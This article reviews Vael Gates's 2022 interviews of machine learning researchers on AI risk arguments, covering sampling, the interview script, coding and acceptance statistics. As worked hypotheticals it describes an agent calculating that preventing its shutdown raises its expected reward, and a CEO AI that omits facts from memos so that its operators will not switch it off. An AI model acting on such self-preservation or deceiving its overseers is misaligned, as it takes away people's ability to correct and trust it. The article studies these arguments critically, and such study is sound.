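# Interview Studies of Machine Learning Researchers on Which AI Risk Arguments Persuade Them

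## The arguments put to researchers and what counts as being persuaded

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs adjust themselves to data or to a score, instead of having their behaviour written out line by line by engineers. It produced most of the well-known AI systems of the past decade. Some people worry that much more capable AI could do enormous harm, including causing human extinction, and a few of them have presented their arguments to machine learning researchers and recorded the responses. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 such researchers in February and March 2022.

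### Who the researchers are, and why anyone asked

"Machine learning researcher" in these studies mostly means a person with a paper at one of the field's large annual conferences (NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR), which includes professors as well as students on their first paper. Gates (2022), in a talk at Stanford that June, described most of the interviewees as men and as doctoral students in their fifth or sixth year. For a later trial of introductory readings, Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, picked authors at random from the 2021 editions of all three conferences. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people, most of them from a pool of NeurIPS authors, and two thirds were academics. The recorded views are therefore largely those of university researchers, and only to a small extent those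 of researchers at the few companies that train the largest models.

When Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, announced Gates's talk, it explained the project by saying that society does not understand how the people developing AI see its benefits and risks. Gates did the interviews because they thought that very general AI would probably arrive within their audience's lifetimes, that it might be hard to control, and that the group working on this problem was growing more slowly than the group making AI more capable. If that is right, new recruits have to come from machine learning, and recruiters need to know what persuades them. Gates (2022) published eleven of the conversations in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* for people planning this kind of outreach. Gates warned that established researchers have settled views of the world, and that changing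 their minds takes a dialogue fitted to the person, in which the relationship matters as well as the argument.

A reader of Gates and Burns's post objected that the project seemed to assume the arguments were correct and only their framing needed work. Gates replied that the interviews did collect researchers' reasons for disagreeing. That reply seems fair, but the number of researchers an argument persuades still doesn't show whether it is correct.

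### What the terms meant in 2022

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) had no fixed meaning in the interviews. Gates used the term loosely for AI with the cognitive abilities to do all current human jobs, including a chief executive's. Field used it for AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. A system could meet Field's definition and still be very bad at running a company, so forecasts of when AGI will come, or denials that it will, do not carry over from Gates's interviews to Field's survey.

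AI safety is the field of preventing harm from AI, and AI alignment is the part that deals with making systems pursue what people intend. In 2022 people also divided safety work by the kind of system it was for. Near-term safety covered the robustness (whether a system holds up on unusual or hostile inputs), privacy and fairness of systems already in use. Long-term safety covered work directed at advanced future systems. Gates used the phrase roughly as a synonym for alignment research, but remarked that it might turn out to be less long-term than one would hope. The border between the two is not sharp. Gates's intuition was that work on robustness would carry over to advanced AI better than work on fairness would. The labels cause confusion mainly in conversation, since a privacy specialist can truthfully say that she works on AI safety without ever having thought about AGI.

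### The misspecified-objective argument

Engineers train a machine learning system to increase a number (a reward) or decrease one (a loss), because they cannot give it their intentions directly. The misspecified-objective argument starts from the difference between what that number measures and what the engineers intend. In the 2022 interviews, Gates called it "the alignment problem".

Suppose a video site rewards its recommender, the software that picks what to show next, for clicks. The owners want satisfied viewers, but satisfaction is hard to observe and clicks are easy to count. One video draws 14 clicks for every 100 viewers offered it, and those who watch it rate their satisfaction at 2 out of 10. Another draws 10 clicks, with satisfaction at 8. The recommender, working as designed, shows the first video because it gets 4 more clicks per 100 viewers, even though its satisfaction rating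 is 6 points lower.

The obvious fix is to add satisfaction to the reward. If each point of satisfaction counts for *w* clicks, the two videos score 14 + 2*w* and 10 + 8*w*, and the more satisfying one scores higher when *w* is greater than two thirds. This works if somebody has noticed the problem and can measure what is missing. But only a minority of viewers rate videos, and ratings are also a proxy, since a video may earn high ones by flattering its audience. People who make the argument expect such problems to continue. Human values are hard to write down, as Gates told the Stanford audience, and they differ between people and cultures and change over time.

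Greater capability can make matters worse. A crude recommender choosing from twenty ordinary videos may never find one that gets many clicks and leaves viewers miserable, but a better one searching millions will find it if it exists. Gates's example came from a boat-racing video game. Designers trained a program on the points it scored, expecting it to learn to win the race, but it found that it could earn more points by circling in one corner of the course and collecting bonus items.

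Gates's version of the argument also claims that this failure is dangerous, which the boat and recommender examples do not establish. A bad recommendation wastes an evening, but grave harm requires a system in charge of something important and an error that goes uncorrected for some time. A researcher can therefore readily accept that the mismatch occurs but doubt that it is dangerous. The worry is old. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener imagined a war-gaming machine whose rules for victory did not match what the country wanted, and which won on points at the cost of national survival.

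### The instrumental-incentive argument

People ordinarily deal with a misbehaving machine by switching it off and fixing it. The instrumental-incentive argument is that a capable system will have reason to prevent this, whatever its goal.

The reasoning uses expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an agent (a system that chooses actions to reach a goal) earns 1 point a day for 100 days, but there is a 50% chance that its operators will shut it off after day 10. Its expected total is 55 points, the average of 100 and 10. If it can prevent the shutdown by giving up 5 points, its total is 95. An agent that picks the action with the higher expected total will therefore prevent the shutdown.

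The agent does better to prevent shutdown when the probability of shutdown, multiplied by the points it would lose, exceeds the points spent on prevention. This doesn't depend on a wish to live, and the points could be for cups of coffee. Here the product is 0.5 × 90 = 45, and prevention takes 5 points. With a 5% chance of shutdown, the product is 4.5, so the agent does better to leave the switch alone. Longer tasks and ways around the operators that use fewer points favor prevention.

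Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, trace the concern to a radio address that Alan Turing gave in 1951, and credit Omohundro, writing in 2008, with the point that self-preservation is a likely subgoal of a machine that has been given some other goal. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the paper and of a leading AI textbook, compressed it into a line that Gates quoted in the talk: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The philosopher Nick Bostrom widened the claim to other subgoals that would serve almost any goal, such as acquiring resources, under the name "instrumental convergence". The name has not travelled far. In Field's survey 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (The abstract has only 21% having heard of it at all, which does not fit with the paper's own table.)

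Gates presented the two arguments as steps in a longer argument. When told that a powerful system may have the wrong objective, most people reply that engineers will find and correct mistakes by trial and error, as they always have. That reply is weaker if a capable system has an incentive to resist correction, and there may then be only one chance to get the objective right. A researcher can agree with both arguments without accepting the other steps that lead to human extinction, which are that someone builds such systems, companies release them without aligning them well enough, and the systems can overpower the people who object.

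There is also a serious technical reply to the instrumental-incentive argument, and some of the researchers who made it take the underlying danger seriously. The calculation above rests on the assumption that the points fully define what is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, leaving the human free to press the off switch.

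Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −8. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 3.2 = 2.8, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human knows which case holds and stops the robot only when the action is bad, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot gains 3.2 by leaving the switch working, because the human's decision reflects information the robot lacks.

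This result holds only if the robot is uncertain and the human is a reasonably good judge. If the human decides by coin toss whether to press the switch, waiting is worth only 1.4 and the robot does better to act at once. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. So only some designs have an incentive to resist shutdown, and whether anyone can build the safer design at scale is a separate question. A researcher who answers "it depends how you build it" is close to what the paper shows, but whoever codes the interview still has to decide whether that answer counts as agreement.

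### Present-day failures

Both arguments concern systems that did not exist in 2022. People also worry about existing AI, including algorithms that treat one group worse than another, classifiers that fail after a small change to their input, software for surveillance or manipulation, and deliberate misuse of systems that work as intended. When Gates asked an open-ended question about risks, before raising any argument, interviewees mentioned many such concerns.

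Present-day failures need no forecast, which is a large advantage with an audience that likes evidence, but not all of them clearly support the arguments about advanced AI. The boat that went round in circles can serve as evidence because it is a small example of a misspecified objective in an existing system. Bias or misuse may instead give researchers a reason to work on harms that are already here. The instrumental-incentive argument had no such examples at the time. Gates told the Stanford audience in June 2022 that nothing like it happened in current systems, which were not yet good enough at reasoning. Interviewees therefore had to judge the argument on its reasoning alone.

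### Valid, changed, acted

The interviews used "valid" loosely, for answers that broadly agreed with an argument. In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. Agreeing with an argument when asked doesn't show what the person thought before the interview.

Field had respondents rate nine statements before and after reading a short passage, so the survey could register any shift in their beliefs. Gates relied on memory, emailing interviewees some months later to ask whether the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. A "yes" doesn't show which way someone's beliefs moved, and could come from a person who had become more certain that the worry about AI was overblown. Some may also have said yes out of politeness, since people tend to give the answer they think the researcher hopes for. Gates and Burns measured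 neither immediate nor lasting changes in belief, and instead asked how much researchers liked each reading, agreed with it and learned from it. A commenter suggested asking how much each reading had shifted views on existential risk, because a gentle text that hardly mentions catastrophe may please everyone without changing anyone's views.

Acting on an argument takes more effort than agreeing with it. Gates's email also asked about new actions at work, which could mean anything from reading a paper to changing fields. Few interviewees wanted to change fields, which Gates thought reasonable given the effort involved. Someone could also believe the arguments and still not change fields. One reply under Gates and Burns's post argued that a person with selfish aims may rationally continue doing AI research even if the risk is high.

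A hypothetical doctoral student, Lena, trains software to find tumours in scans. In the interview she immediately calls the misspecified-objective argument valid, because one of her models once learned to recognise the hospital's scanner instead of the tumour. She has believed this for years. She rejects the instrumental-incentive argument because people can always pull the plug, and Gates asks whether a system cleverer than its operators might foresee that. She keeps thinking about the question, and by summer she puts the chance of serious trouble from advanced AI at 5%, where before she would have said 1%. When the follow-up email comes, she reports a lasting effect but no new actions, since her thesis is due and her supervisor's grant funds tumour research.

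The tallies count Lena as having rejected the argument that shifted her views and accepted one that taught her nothing. If the interview had only reminded her to check her next model for scanner artefacts, she would have been counted among those who acted, even though her views on AGI had not changed.

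## The 2022 interviews: sample, script and coding

Gates did all 97 interviews over Zoom, each lasting roughly 40 to 60 minutes, and paid the interviewees. How an interviewee was counted depended partly on which questions Gates decided to ask and partly on who coded the transcript. Gates was a cognitive scientist who had finished a doctorate at Berkeley the year before, on models of how people collaborate, according to Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Vael Gates* (2022).

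### Two projects in one sample

The interviews come from two projects that Gates ran at nearly the same time. The larger was an academic study of 86 researchers, overseen by an institutional review board, a committee that reviews university research on people. Gates did the other 11 interviews outside the university in order to publish anonymised transcripts, and those interviewees agreed to this beforehand.

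All 86 people in the academic study and 6 of the other 11 interviewees came from the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences. The remaining five were recommended. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates describes these five as people who seemed particularly useful to hear from about safety, generally senior researchers at specific organisations. Gates says they had thought an unusual amount about alignment. Gates offered the group of eleven more money than the academic study paid, and doubted that the five would have talked without it.

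Pooling the five experts with the 92 conference authors distorts the results only slightly on questions that nearly everyone answered. If half of the conference authors and all five experts accepted an argument, the pooled share would be 52.6% instead of 50%. The experts affect the results more on questions that Gates asked fewer people. On a question that 55 people answered, the five experts could make up 9% of the answers.

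### The invitation and who answered it

*Interviews*, the project's web page, describes the 92 conference authors as randomly selected, but that can be true only of the people Gates emailed. Gates recalled, without looking it up, that usually fewer than 5% responded. Even at 5%, Gates would have needed to email 1,840 researchers to get 92 interviews, so more than 1,700 people with similar credentials were not interviewed.

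The email offered a set payment for a set amount of time, as academic studies usually do. Gates introduced the project as a study of how "productive and active AI researchers" see AI and the future of their field, and gave two sample questions, one about the largest benefits and risks of AI and one about how the recipient would like to change colleagues' perception of it. The email did not mention AI safety because, as Gates (2022) explained at Stanford, that could have biased the sample. This was sensible, since an email about AI catastrophe would have attracted people who already worried about it, and perhaps a few who wanted to dispute it.

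The sample was still self-selected. Gates said the low response rate favoured "friendly, sociable people who wanted to talk about their work", or who wanted to help or to earn the money, and who had time. Friendly people may find it harder to tell a friendly interviewer that an argument is bad, so this probably raised agreement a little. The payment may have partly offset this by bringing in people with no particular interest in the subject. Nobody interviewed the researchers who ignored the email, so the size of either effect is unknown.

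Of the 97 interviewees, 87 (90%) were men, 8 were women and 2 were in neither category. The estimated median age was 30, assuming everyone finished a first degree at 22. Sixty-six (68%) worked in academia, 21 in industry, 7 in both and 3 at research institutes. Fifty-seven worked in the United States, but only 27 had taken their first degree there, while 11 had taken theirs in China and 11 in India. The sample included 38 doctoral students (39%), 10 assistant professors and 3 full professors. Gates's remark at Stanford that most interviewees were upper-level graduate students suggests a narrower spread.

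Gates held the 86 academic interviews between 2 February and 4 March 2022, just before several new systems appeared, including DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and Gato, a single DeepMind model that could play video games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. Interviewees who doubted that AI was becoming more general had not yet seen these systems. Russia invaded Ukraine during the same weeks, and some interviewees brought it up. Gates thought the war may have made people more receptive to the idea of existential risk, but it also led some to rank AI below other dangers, so its overall effect is hard to guess.

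### The script

By 24 March, when Gates interviewed the computational neuroscientist of *Interview with cvgig* (2022), the script followed a regular order. Gates first asked which area of AI the interviewee worked on, what excited and worried them most about AI, and what the world would look like in at least 50 years. The neuroscientist worried about government surveillance and military targeting. The opening questions came before any argument, so the answers show which risks people already had in mind.

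Gates then gave what Gates called "a bit of a spiel". It asked the interviewee to consider AGI and recalled the ten years between AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and GPT-3, a language model that could also translate and write some code. Gates said that if money, talent and better hardware kept coming, such systems might scale up to very general ones, or researchers might hit a ceiling and need a new approach. Gates then asked whether we would ever get a "CEO AI or a scientist AI", and if so, when. Most of the spiel is a case for AGI, with about a sentence on the other side, so it probably raised the number of people who said that AGI would come.

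For the misspecified-objective argument, Gates asked interviewees to imagine telling the CEO AI to maximise profit but try not to run out of money, exploit people or cause side effects. Gates explained that engineers are not yet good at turning such wishes into mathematics that a system can optimise, and that this might get harder as systems deal with more of the real world. For the probe, Gates asked what interviewees thought of the claim that very intelligent systems "will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended them to" and that this failure is dangerous.

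The example for the instrumental-incentive argument used the same CEO AI. Its operators must approve any big plan, and they want a one-page memo. The AI has far more information than fits on a page, and it notices that when it includes certain facts, people shut it off, which makes it less likely to reach its profit goal. So it leaves those facts out. Gates stressed that nobody had built self-preservation into this system. The second probe was the claim that such systems will have reason to make sure "they are not shut off or limited in pursuing their goals", and that this is also dangerous.

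The memo is a better example than a robot guarding its off switch, since people often write selective memos. But it assumes a system that can plan several steps ahead and predict how its readers will react. Gates asked the same questions of people who had just said that AGI would never come, so they had to judge a system they thought would never exist.

Each probe also contains two claims, that the behaviour would occur and that it would be dangerous, and an interviewee may accept only the first. When Gates tried the instrumental-incentive question on the Stanford audience, one person typed, "Yes, on the incentive, unsure of the danger." That answer doesn't fit well into a count of people who found the argument valid or invalid. Asking about each claim separately would have avoided the problem.

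After the two arguments, Gates asked whether the interviewee had heard of AI safety and AI alignment. The neuroscientist knew the first term but not the second. Gates explained alignment, claimed that a system smarter than people and working against them would be an existential risk, and asked what would cause the interviewee to work on preventing such risks. Gates ended by asking whether the interviewee had changed their mind about anything and how they had found the interview. The neuroscientist had not changed their mind but had enjoyed the talk.

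The script was different at the start of the study. On 2 February, the first day of the academic interviews, Gates (2022), in *Interview with David Duvenaud*, told Duvenaud, a machine learning professor in Toronto, that there were four sections of questions, beginning with his motivation for his work. The published transcript doesn't mention the CEO AI, and Gates puts neither argument to him. Gates asks when AGI will come without giving the spiel, as a "sort of unrelated question". Duvenaud estimated that he had spent hundreds of hours thinking about AGI, and he remarked that you can never be sure people aren't mistaken about what they want, or unable to put it into words. A coder would have had to infer his verdict on the misspecified-objective argument from comments like this.

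### An interviewer who argued back

Gates wanted to explore opinions and arguments, and often replied when interviewees objected, which survey interviewers normally don't do. For example, the neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig* said that general AI would require many huge technological steps. Gates answered that DeepMind and OpenAI kept getting results that Gates would not have expected from just making models larger. The neuroscientist agreed that the results were extremely impressive but stayed sceptical.

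Gates's replies made the transcripts richer, because researchers had to give better reasons. But Gates mostly argued in one direction. Interviewees who accepted an argument at once seldom had to defend it, while those who rejected it might hear several replies. The analysis counted anyone who called an argument valid at any point as accepting it, including people who gave way only for a moment and people who agreed at first but had doubts later.

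Gates also had a stake in the answers, and interviewees could often tell. The neuroscientist heard that the alignment community had money and that Gates thought technical safety work was important before getting the question about changing their mind. At the very end, the neuroscientist asked what the interview was for, and Gates described themself as part of the alignment community, though not doing technical work. The project's web page, *Interviews*, pairs researchers' common responses with possible counterarguments, which is useful for outreach but is not what a neutral pollster would publish. A demand effect, in which people answer to please the researcher, is therefore likely. It should be strongest for the closing questions, after interviewees have had 40 minutes to work out what Gates hopes to hear.

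Gates saw the interviewer's influence as part of the method. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, they compare the interviews to therapy, where the relationship between the two people also affects how open the conversation is. Gates suspected that an interviewer has to be at least partly an insider, and thought it helped that they came across as friendly, knew the arguments and held a post at Stanford. If Gates is right, some of the agreement is a response to Gates personally. Because Gates conducted all 97 interviews, it is impossible to tell how much. A second interviewer using the same script, preferably one who doubted the arguments, would have given some idea.

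### Questions that sceptics did not get

Gates did not ask every interviewee every question. Some questions were added to the script late, some interviews ran out of time, and in others Gates skipped a question because the interviewee seemed frustrated.

| Question | Interviewees with an answer (of 97) | Main reason for the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| What motivates you in your work? | 22 | Gates dropped it after the early interviews |
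| What are the biggest risks of AI? | 95 | Few gaps |
| When will we get AGI? | 96 | Few gaps |
| Misspecified-objective argument | 95 | Few gaps |
| Instrumental-incentive argument | 91 | Some interviews ran out of time |
| What should your colleagues believe about AI? | 41 | Gates often left it out |
| Would you work on alignment? | 55 | Gates asked later interviewees more often, and sceptics less often |
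| Have you changed your mind? | 58 | Gates added it late, and tended to skip people who seemed unmoved or frustrated |

Answers on the instrumental-incentive argument are missing for six of the 97 interviewees. Gates sometimes didn't reach that question because the earlier ones took so long, and long debates were probably more common with sceptics. The measured acceptance rate may therefore be slightly higher than it would have been among all 97, but six people are too few to change it much.

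Among interviewees who rejected the instrumental-incentive argument, 78% have no answer to the question about working on alignment, compared with 25% of those who accepted the argument. This gap could inflate the share who appear willing to work on alignment. Suppose that 50 people accept an argument and 50 reject it, and that 20 of the accepters and 5 of the rejecters would consider working on the problem. The true share is 25%. If an interviewer asks 40 typical accepters and 10 typical rejecters, 16 accepters and 1 rejecter will say yes, and the reported share will be 34%. The real distortion could be smaller or larger, depending on how closely the few rejecters who were asked resembled those who were not.

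The question about changed minds shows the same bias more plainly, because Gates tended not to ask it of the people who seemed least likely to say yes. The share who reported a change is therefore almost certainly too high for the whole group. It is also harder to interpret because Gates added the question late. Most of the answers come from the second half of the project, when Gates had more practice and interviewees had a war in Europe on their minds.

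The July 2022 follow-up avoided this problem. Gates sent the same three questions to all 86 people in the academic study, regardless of what they had said in their interviews, and 82 replied.

### Coding the transcripts

Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang read most of the transcripts and tagged common responses with short labels, so that answers given in free conversation could be counted. Gates helped and made occasional corrections, and Maheen Shermohammed then did the statistics. The team developed the tags as it went along, aiming to describe common themes, and did not write definitions for them. One person could receive several tags, even contradictory ones, because people changed their answers during the hour.

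Huang was not blinded to who gave each answer or what that person had said elsewhere. A coder who has just read someone dismiss AGI may take their vague answer about shutdown as a rejection, but read the same words more favorably from an enthusiast. This would strengthen the correlation between different answers by the same person. *Interviews* reports one such correlation among its main findings: people who thought the arguments valid also tended to think AGI would happen. The correlation may well be real, but unblinded coding would produce some of it anyway.

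Gates also did not check all of the tags, and there was no independent second coder. Asked about the instrumental-incentive argument, the neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig* replied that it was "very dependent on the objective function", that maximising profit would be a ridiculous goal for a CEO robot, and that simple objectives have pathological consequences in large systems. One coder could fairly record this as agreement that the danger is real, while another could record it as the objection that nobody sensible would design the system that way. If a second coder had reversed one in ten verdicts on the misspecified-objective argument, nine or ten of the 95 answers would have changed, and the share of people accepting it could have shifted by as much as ten percentage points.

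The team labelled each interviewee's research field twice, once from the interview and once from the person's website and Google Scholar profile, and the two sets of labels did not match closely. They preferred the second set, partly because the tagger was more experienced by then, and partly because it gave a higher correlation across fields between accepting one argument and accepting the other (0.55, against 0.43 with the interview labels). The second reason is weak because it assumes that responses to the two arguments reflect much the same attitude, and because the difference could easily be chance with only a dozen or so fields in each comparison. Several fields also had fewer than ten interviewees, so claims about robotics researchers, for example, rest on very few people.

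### The published transcripts

In May 2022 Gates put the first eleven transcripts online and wrote that those of the other 86 interviewees would stay private. But the first question in the July email was a request for consent to publish. Seventy-two people agreed, which with the first eleven makes the 83 that *Interviews* reports. Duvenaud and Michael Littman, another AI researcher, later let Gates publish their transcripts under their own names.

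Readers can check most of the coding against the 83 published transcripts. The team also released a document that pairs tags with quotations, and invited others to tag the material more systematically. That would mostly take time, since the conversations lasted at least 40 minutes each, or at least 55 hours in total. A recount would still lack the other 14 transcripts, and if the people who declined to publish them were also the most irritated by the conversation, it would lean slightly towards the friendlier interviews.

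## Which arguments interviewees accepted

Gates had answers from 95 people on the misspecified-objective argument, and 55 of them (58%) called it valid at some point in their interview. For the instrumental-incentive argument, 55 of 91 (60%) did. *Interviews* describes participants as "pretty split" on both arguments, which seems fair.

The two-point gap comes only from missing answers. If everyone without an answer had rejected the argument, both figures would be 55 of 97, or 57%. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about ten points.

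In June 2022, while the team was still tagging transcripts, Gates told the Stanford audience that researchers had been "much less agreeable" about the instrumental-incentive argument than about the earlier questions. The final counts don't support this. Gates may have been remembering the debates, in which interviewees spent a lot of time on that argument and often pushed back. Reluctant agreement after a long dispute counts the same in the tally as immediate agreement.

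### People who gave both answers

For each argument, these counts include everyone who ever called it valid. This is generous, because many interviewees called the same argument both valid and invalid during the hour-long interview.

| | Misspecified-objective argument | Instrumental-incentive argument |
|---|---|---|
| People with an answer | 95 | 91 |
| Called it valid at some point | 55 (58%) | 55 (60%) |
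| Called it invalid at some point | 58 (61%) | 51 (56%) |
| Never called it valid | 40 | 36 |
| Called it both valid and invalid | at least 18 | at least 15 |
| Accepted it throughout | at most 37 (39%) | at most 40 (44%) |

The last two rows are calculated from the others. Of the 95 people who answered about the misspecified-objective argument, 55 said it was valid and 58 said it was invalid. These add up to 113, so at least 18 people said both, and at most 37 accepted the argument throughout. Of the 91 who answered about the instrumental-incentive argument, 55 said valid and 51 said invalid, so at least 15 said both and at most 40 accepted it throughout.

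The true number of people who called the misspecified-objective argument both valid and invalid is probably higher, because the 40 who never called it valid include some whose answers were uncertain or hard to classify. If five of those 40 never called it invalid either, then 23 people called it both, and only 32 accepted it throughout.

Most interviewees accepted the misspecified-objective argument at some point, and most also rejected it at some point. Neither count shows where people ended up, which is what matters for studying persuasion. Suppose one researcher agrees at minute 25 but decides at minute 30 that testing would catch the problem, while another starts with that objection and then gives it up. The "ever valid" rule, which counts anyone who accepted the argument at any point, would count both as accepters. A rule that excludes anyone who ever rejected it would count neither,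 although the argument did persuade the second researcher.

The team did not publish the order in which people gave their two verdicts. On a separate question about AGI, nine people both denied that it would ever come and gave a date for it. Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, checked four of the nine and found that the denial came first each time. This fits with people moving towards the interviewer's view, but it is only four people, and on a different question. Anyone could do the same check for the two arguments with the public transcripts.

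Neither argument was clearly more persuasive. The instrumental-incentive argument is ahead by about two points under the "ever valid" rule and by about five on the upper limits for consistent acceptance, but both differences could easily be due to chance. Gates also always presented the arguments in the same order, so interviewees judged the second after discussing the first for 10 or 20 minutes. To compare them properly, an interviewer would have to randomize the order or give each person only one argument.

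### Accepting both arguments

Each argument is only part of the case for worrying about advanced AI. Of the 90 interviewees with an answer on both, between 32 and 38 (36% to 42%) accepted both.

The range comes from the July follow-up. Of the 82 people who replied to it, 30 had accepted both arguments in their interviews. Among the other 15 interviewees, whom Gates did not email or who did not reply, 8 accepted the misspecified-objective argument and 9 accepted the instrumental-incentive argument, so between 2 and 8 of them accepted both.

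This overlap is surprisingly small. If people's verdicts on the two arguments were independent, about 35% (58% of 60%) would accept both, which is 31 or 32 people. The actual number is the same or slightly higher. One would expect a closer link, because the second argument builds on the first. An AI system gains by hiding facts from its operators only if its objective differs from what they want.

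Gates measures "sympathy" to AI risk arguments mainly by whether interviewees accepted both arguments, reasoning that this should be more robust than either answer alone. That would be right if the two questions measured the same attitude with some noise, but the small overlap suggests that they mostly don't. The overlap could also be small because the tagging was very noisy, which would weaken any link between the two answers.

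Between 72 and 78 of the 96 people who answered either question (75% to 81%) accepted at least one argument. The share of researchers who accept "AI risk arguments" can therefore be about 40% or nearly 80%, depending on the definition.

### What people were agreeing to

The computational neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig* was one of the 55 who accepted the misspecified-objective argument, and began the reply to Gates's question with "Oh, I completely agree." The neuroscientist said that somebody has to state an optimising system's objective clearly, however good the system is, and that the chance of a society or a company ever agreeing on one was "very dubious".

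Gates had just said that engineers are bad at translating human wishes into mathematics, a problem that better engineering might fix. The neuroscientist instead thought there was no agreed set of wishes to translate. To give people what they want, the neuroscientist said, the system would have to "either be a person" or be in complete control of people, and then it would no longer be a CEO. A "valid" tag covers both views, although they lead to different research. Someone with Gates's view might work on learning objectives from human feedback, while someone with the neuroscientist's view might think that a waste of time until people have settled whose preferences count.

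The neuroscientist who agreed completely had not ranked AI high among the world's dangers 20 minutes earlier. Before making any argument, Gates had asked what worried them most about the next 50 years. The neuroscientist thought society might collapse, but didn't expect AI to be the reason, and called climate change, a pandemic or nuclear war "much more likely".

Of the 55 interviewees who accepted the misspecified-objective argument, 30 did not know the term "AI alignment", the name of the research field built around it. Among all interviewees, 41% had heard of alignment, which implies acceptance rates of about 64% for them and 53% for the others. Familiarity with the subject may make people slightly more likely to accept the argument, but about half of those new to the subject accepted it within an hour. Some of them may have known the idea under another name, since anyone who has trained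 a system by trial and error knows the problem of a badly chosen reward.

The five invited experts barely affect the overall acceptance rate for the misspecified-objective argument. Even if all five accepted it, 56% of the other 90 people with an answer did too.

### Differences by field

The table gives the share of interviewees in each field who accepted each argument at some point. The team took the field labels from websites and Google Scholar profiles, and one person can have several. The number of people shown for each field includes only those with an answer on the instrumental-incentive argument, and the number for the other argument can differ by one or two.

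| Field | People | Accepted misspecified-objective argument | Accepted instrumental-incentive argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 9 | 88% | 78% |
| Near-term safety and related | 17 | 82% | 71% |
| Reinforcement learning | 19 | 70% | 58% |
| Deep learning | 25 | 65% | 68% |
| Robotics | 8 | 62% | 50% |
| Optimization | 13 | 62% | 54% |
| Applications and data analysis | 19 | 58% | 58% |
| Computational neuroscience and biology | 9 | 50% | 56% |
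| Mathematics and theory | 16 | 44% | 56% |
| Computer vision | 19 | 43% | 53% |
| Natural language processing | 11 | 42% | 55% |
| Computing | 6 | 33% | 67% |

Researchers in computer vision (interpreting images) and natural language processing (handling text and speech) were among the more sceptical. More than 80% of the language researchers rejected at least one of the two arguments. People in inference, which generally means using statistics to draw conclusions from data, accepted the arguments most often, followed by people in near-term safety. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a reward, were also among the most likely to accept the misspecified-objective argument. This makes sense, because they choose rewards and see the effects of bad choices.

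Most rows of the table don't need such an explanation, though it is easy to invent one for any of them. If the true acceptance rate in every field were 58%, a group of about 20 people would still have a rate of 43% or lower roughly one time in eight. With a dozen fields, one or two should look as sceptical as computer vision by chance alone. In inference, one person's answer changes the acceptance rate by 11 percentage points.

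Some differences between fields also depend on which set of labels is used. Under the labels based on the interviews, deep learning is one of the more sceptical fields, with 45% of about 10 people accepting the misspecified-objective argument, compared with 65% of about 25 in the table. Robotics researchers are the most sceptical about instrumental incentives under both sets, but there are only eight of them in the table and five under the interview-based labels. Computer vision is near the sceptical end under both sets and near-term safety is near the accepting end, so these two patterns are slightly more trustworthy than the others.

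Gates called the field analyses "chaotic" and warned readers not to trust them, but still planned to approach more people in inference and reinforcement learning and fewer in computer vision and optimization. Using the analyses to break ties when choosing whom to email is reasonable, since a wrong guess does little harm, but they would be a bad reason to dismiss a whole field.

### University rank and citations

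Gates also concluded that top researchers were more sympathetic to the arguments. The main evidence is a correlation between accepting both arguments and the overall rank of the interviewee's university in *U.S. News & World Report*. Among 67 people, Spearman's rho, which measures how closely two orderings match on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.37. The best universities have the lowest rank numbers, so the negative value means that people at better-ranked universities accepted both arguments more often. The correlation was weaker for each argument separately, at −0.28 for the misspecified-objective argument and −0.24 for the instrumental-incentive argument.

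The correlation of −0.37 has a p-value of 0.002, which is the probability of seeing a correlation at least this strong if university rank and acceptance were unrelated. That would be strong evidence from a single planned test, but the team did not correct for the number of tests. Shermohammed calculated at least 366 correlations between people's characteristics and their answers using one set of field labels, and at least 352 using the other. If the characteristics and answers were all unrelated, about 5% of the correlations, or roughly 18 in each set, would still have a p-value below 0.05. Shermohammed found 17 in one set and 26 in the other.

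If all 366 pairs were unrelated, about 0.7 correlations as strong as the one for university rank would be expected by chance. Finding one is therefore unremarkable, and the team warned against calling any of these results significant. The 0.7 figure is rough because many of the tests overlap. For example, the measure of accepting both arguments is built from the answers on each.

Two further details make the link look doubtful. The team also recorded each university's computer science rank, which ought to matter more for a machine learning researcher than the overall rank, but only the overall rank appears in the list of correlations with p-values below 0.05. The link may also partly reflect who was in the sample. It covers only academics, and all three interviewees who already worked on alignment were academics who accepted both arguments. If those three were at famous universities, they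 account for some of the link. However, the link has the same direction for both arguments, even though people's answers to the two were almost unrelated, which is mild evidence of a real link.

The evidence on citations is weaker. A researcher's h-index is the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each. The median in the sample was 8. After the team removed one extreme value, people who accepted both arguments had a notably higher average h-index than people who rejected at least one. But a few very senior people can raise an average h-index a lot. If 33 accepters have an h-index of 12 and five others who are invited senior experts have 50, the average is 17. Rank correlations are much less sensitive to such extreme values, and none between h-index and acceptance had a p-value below 0.05.

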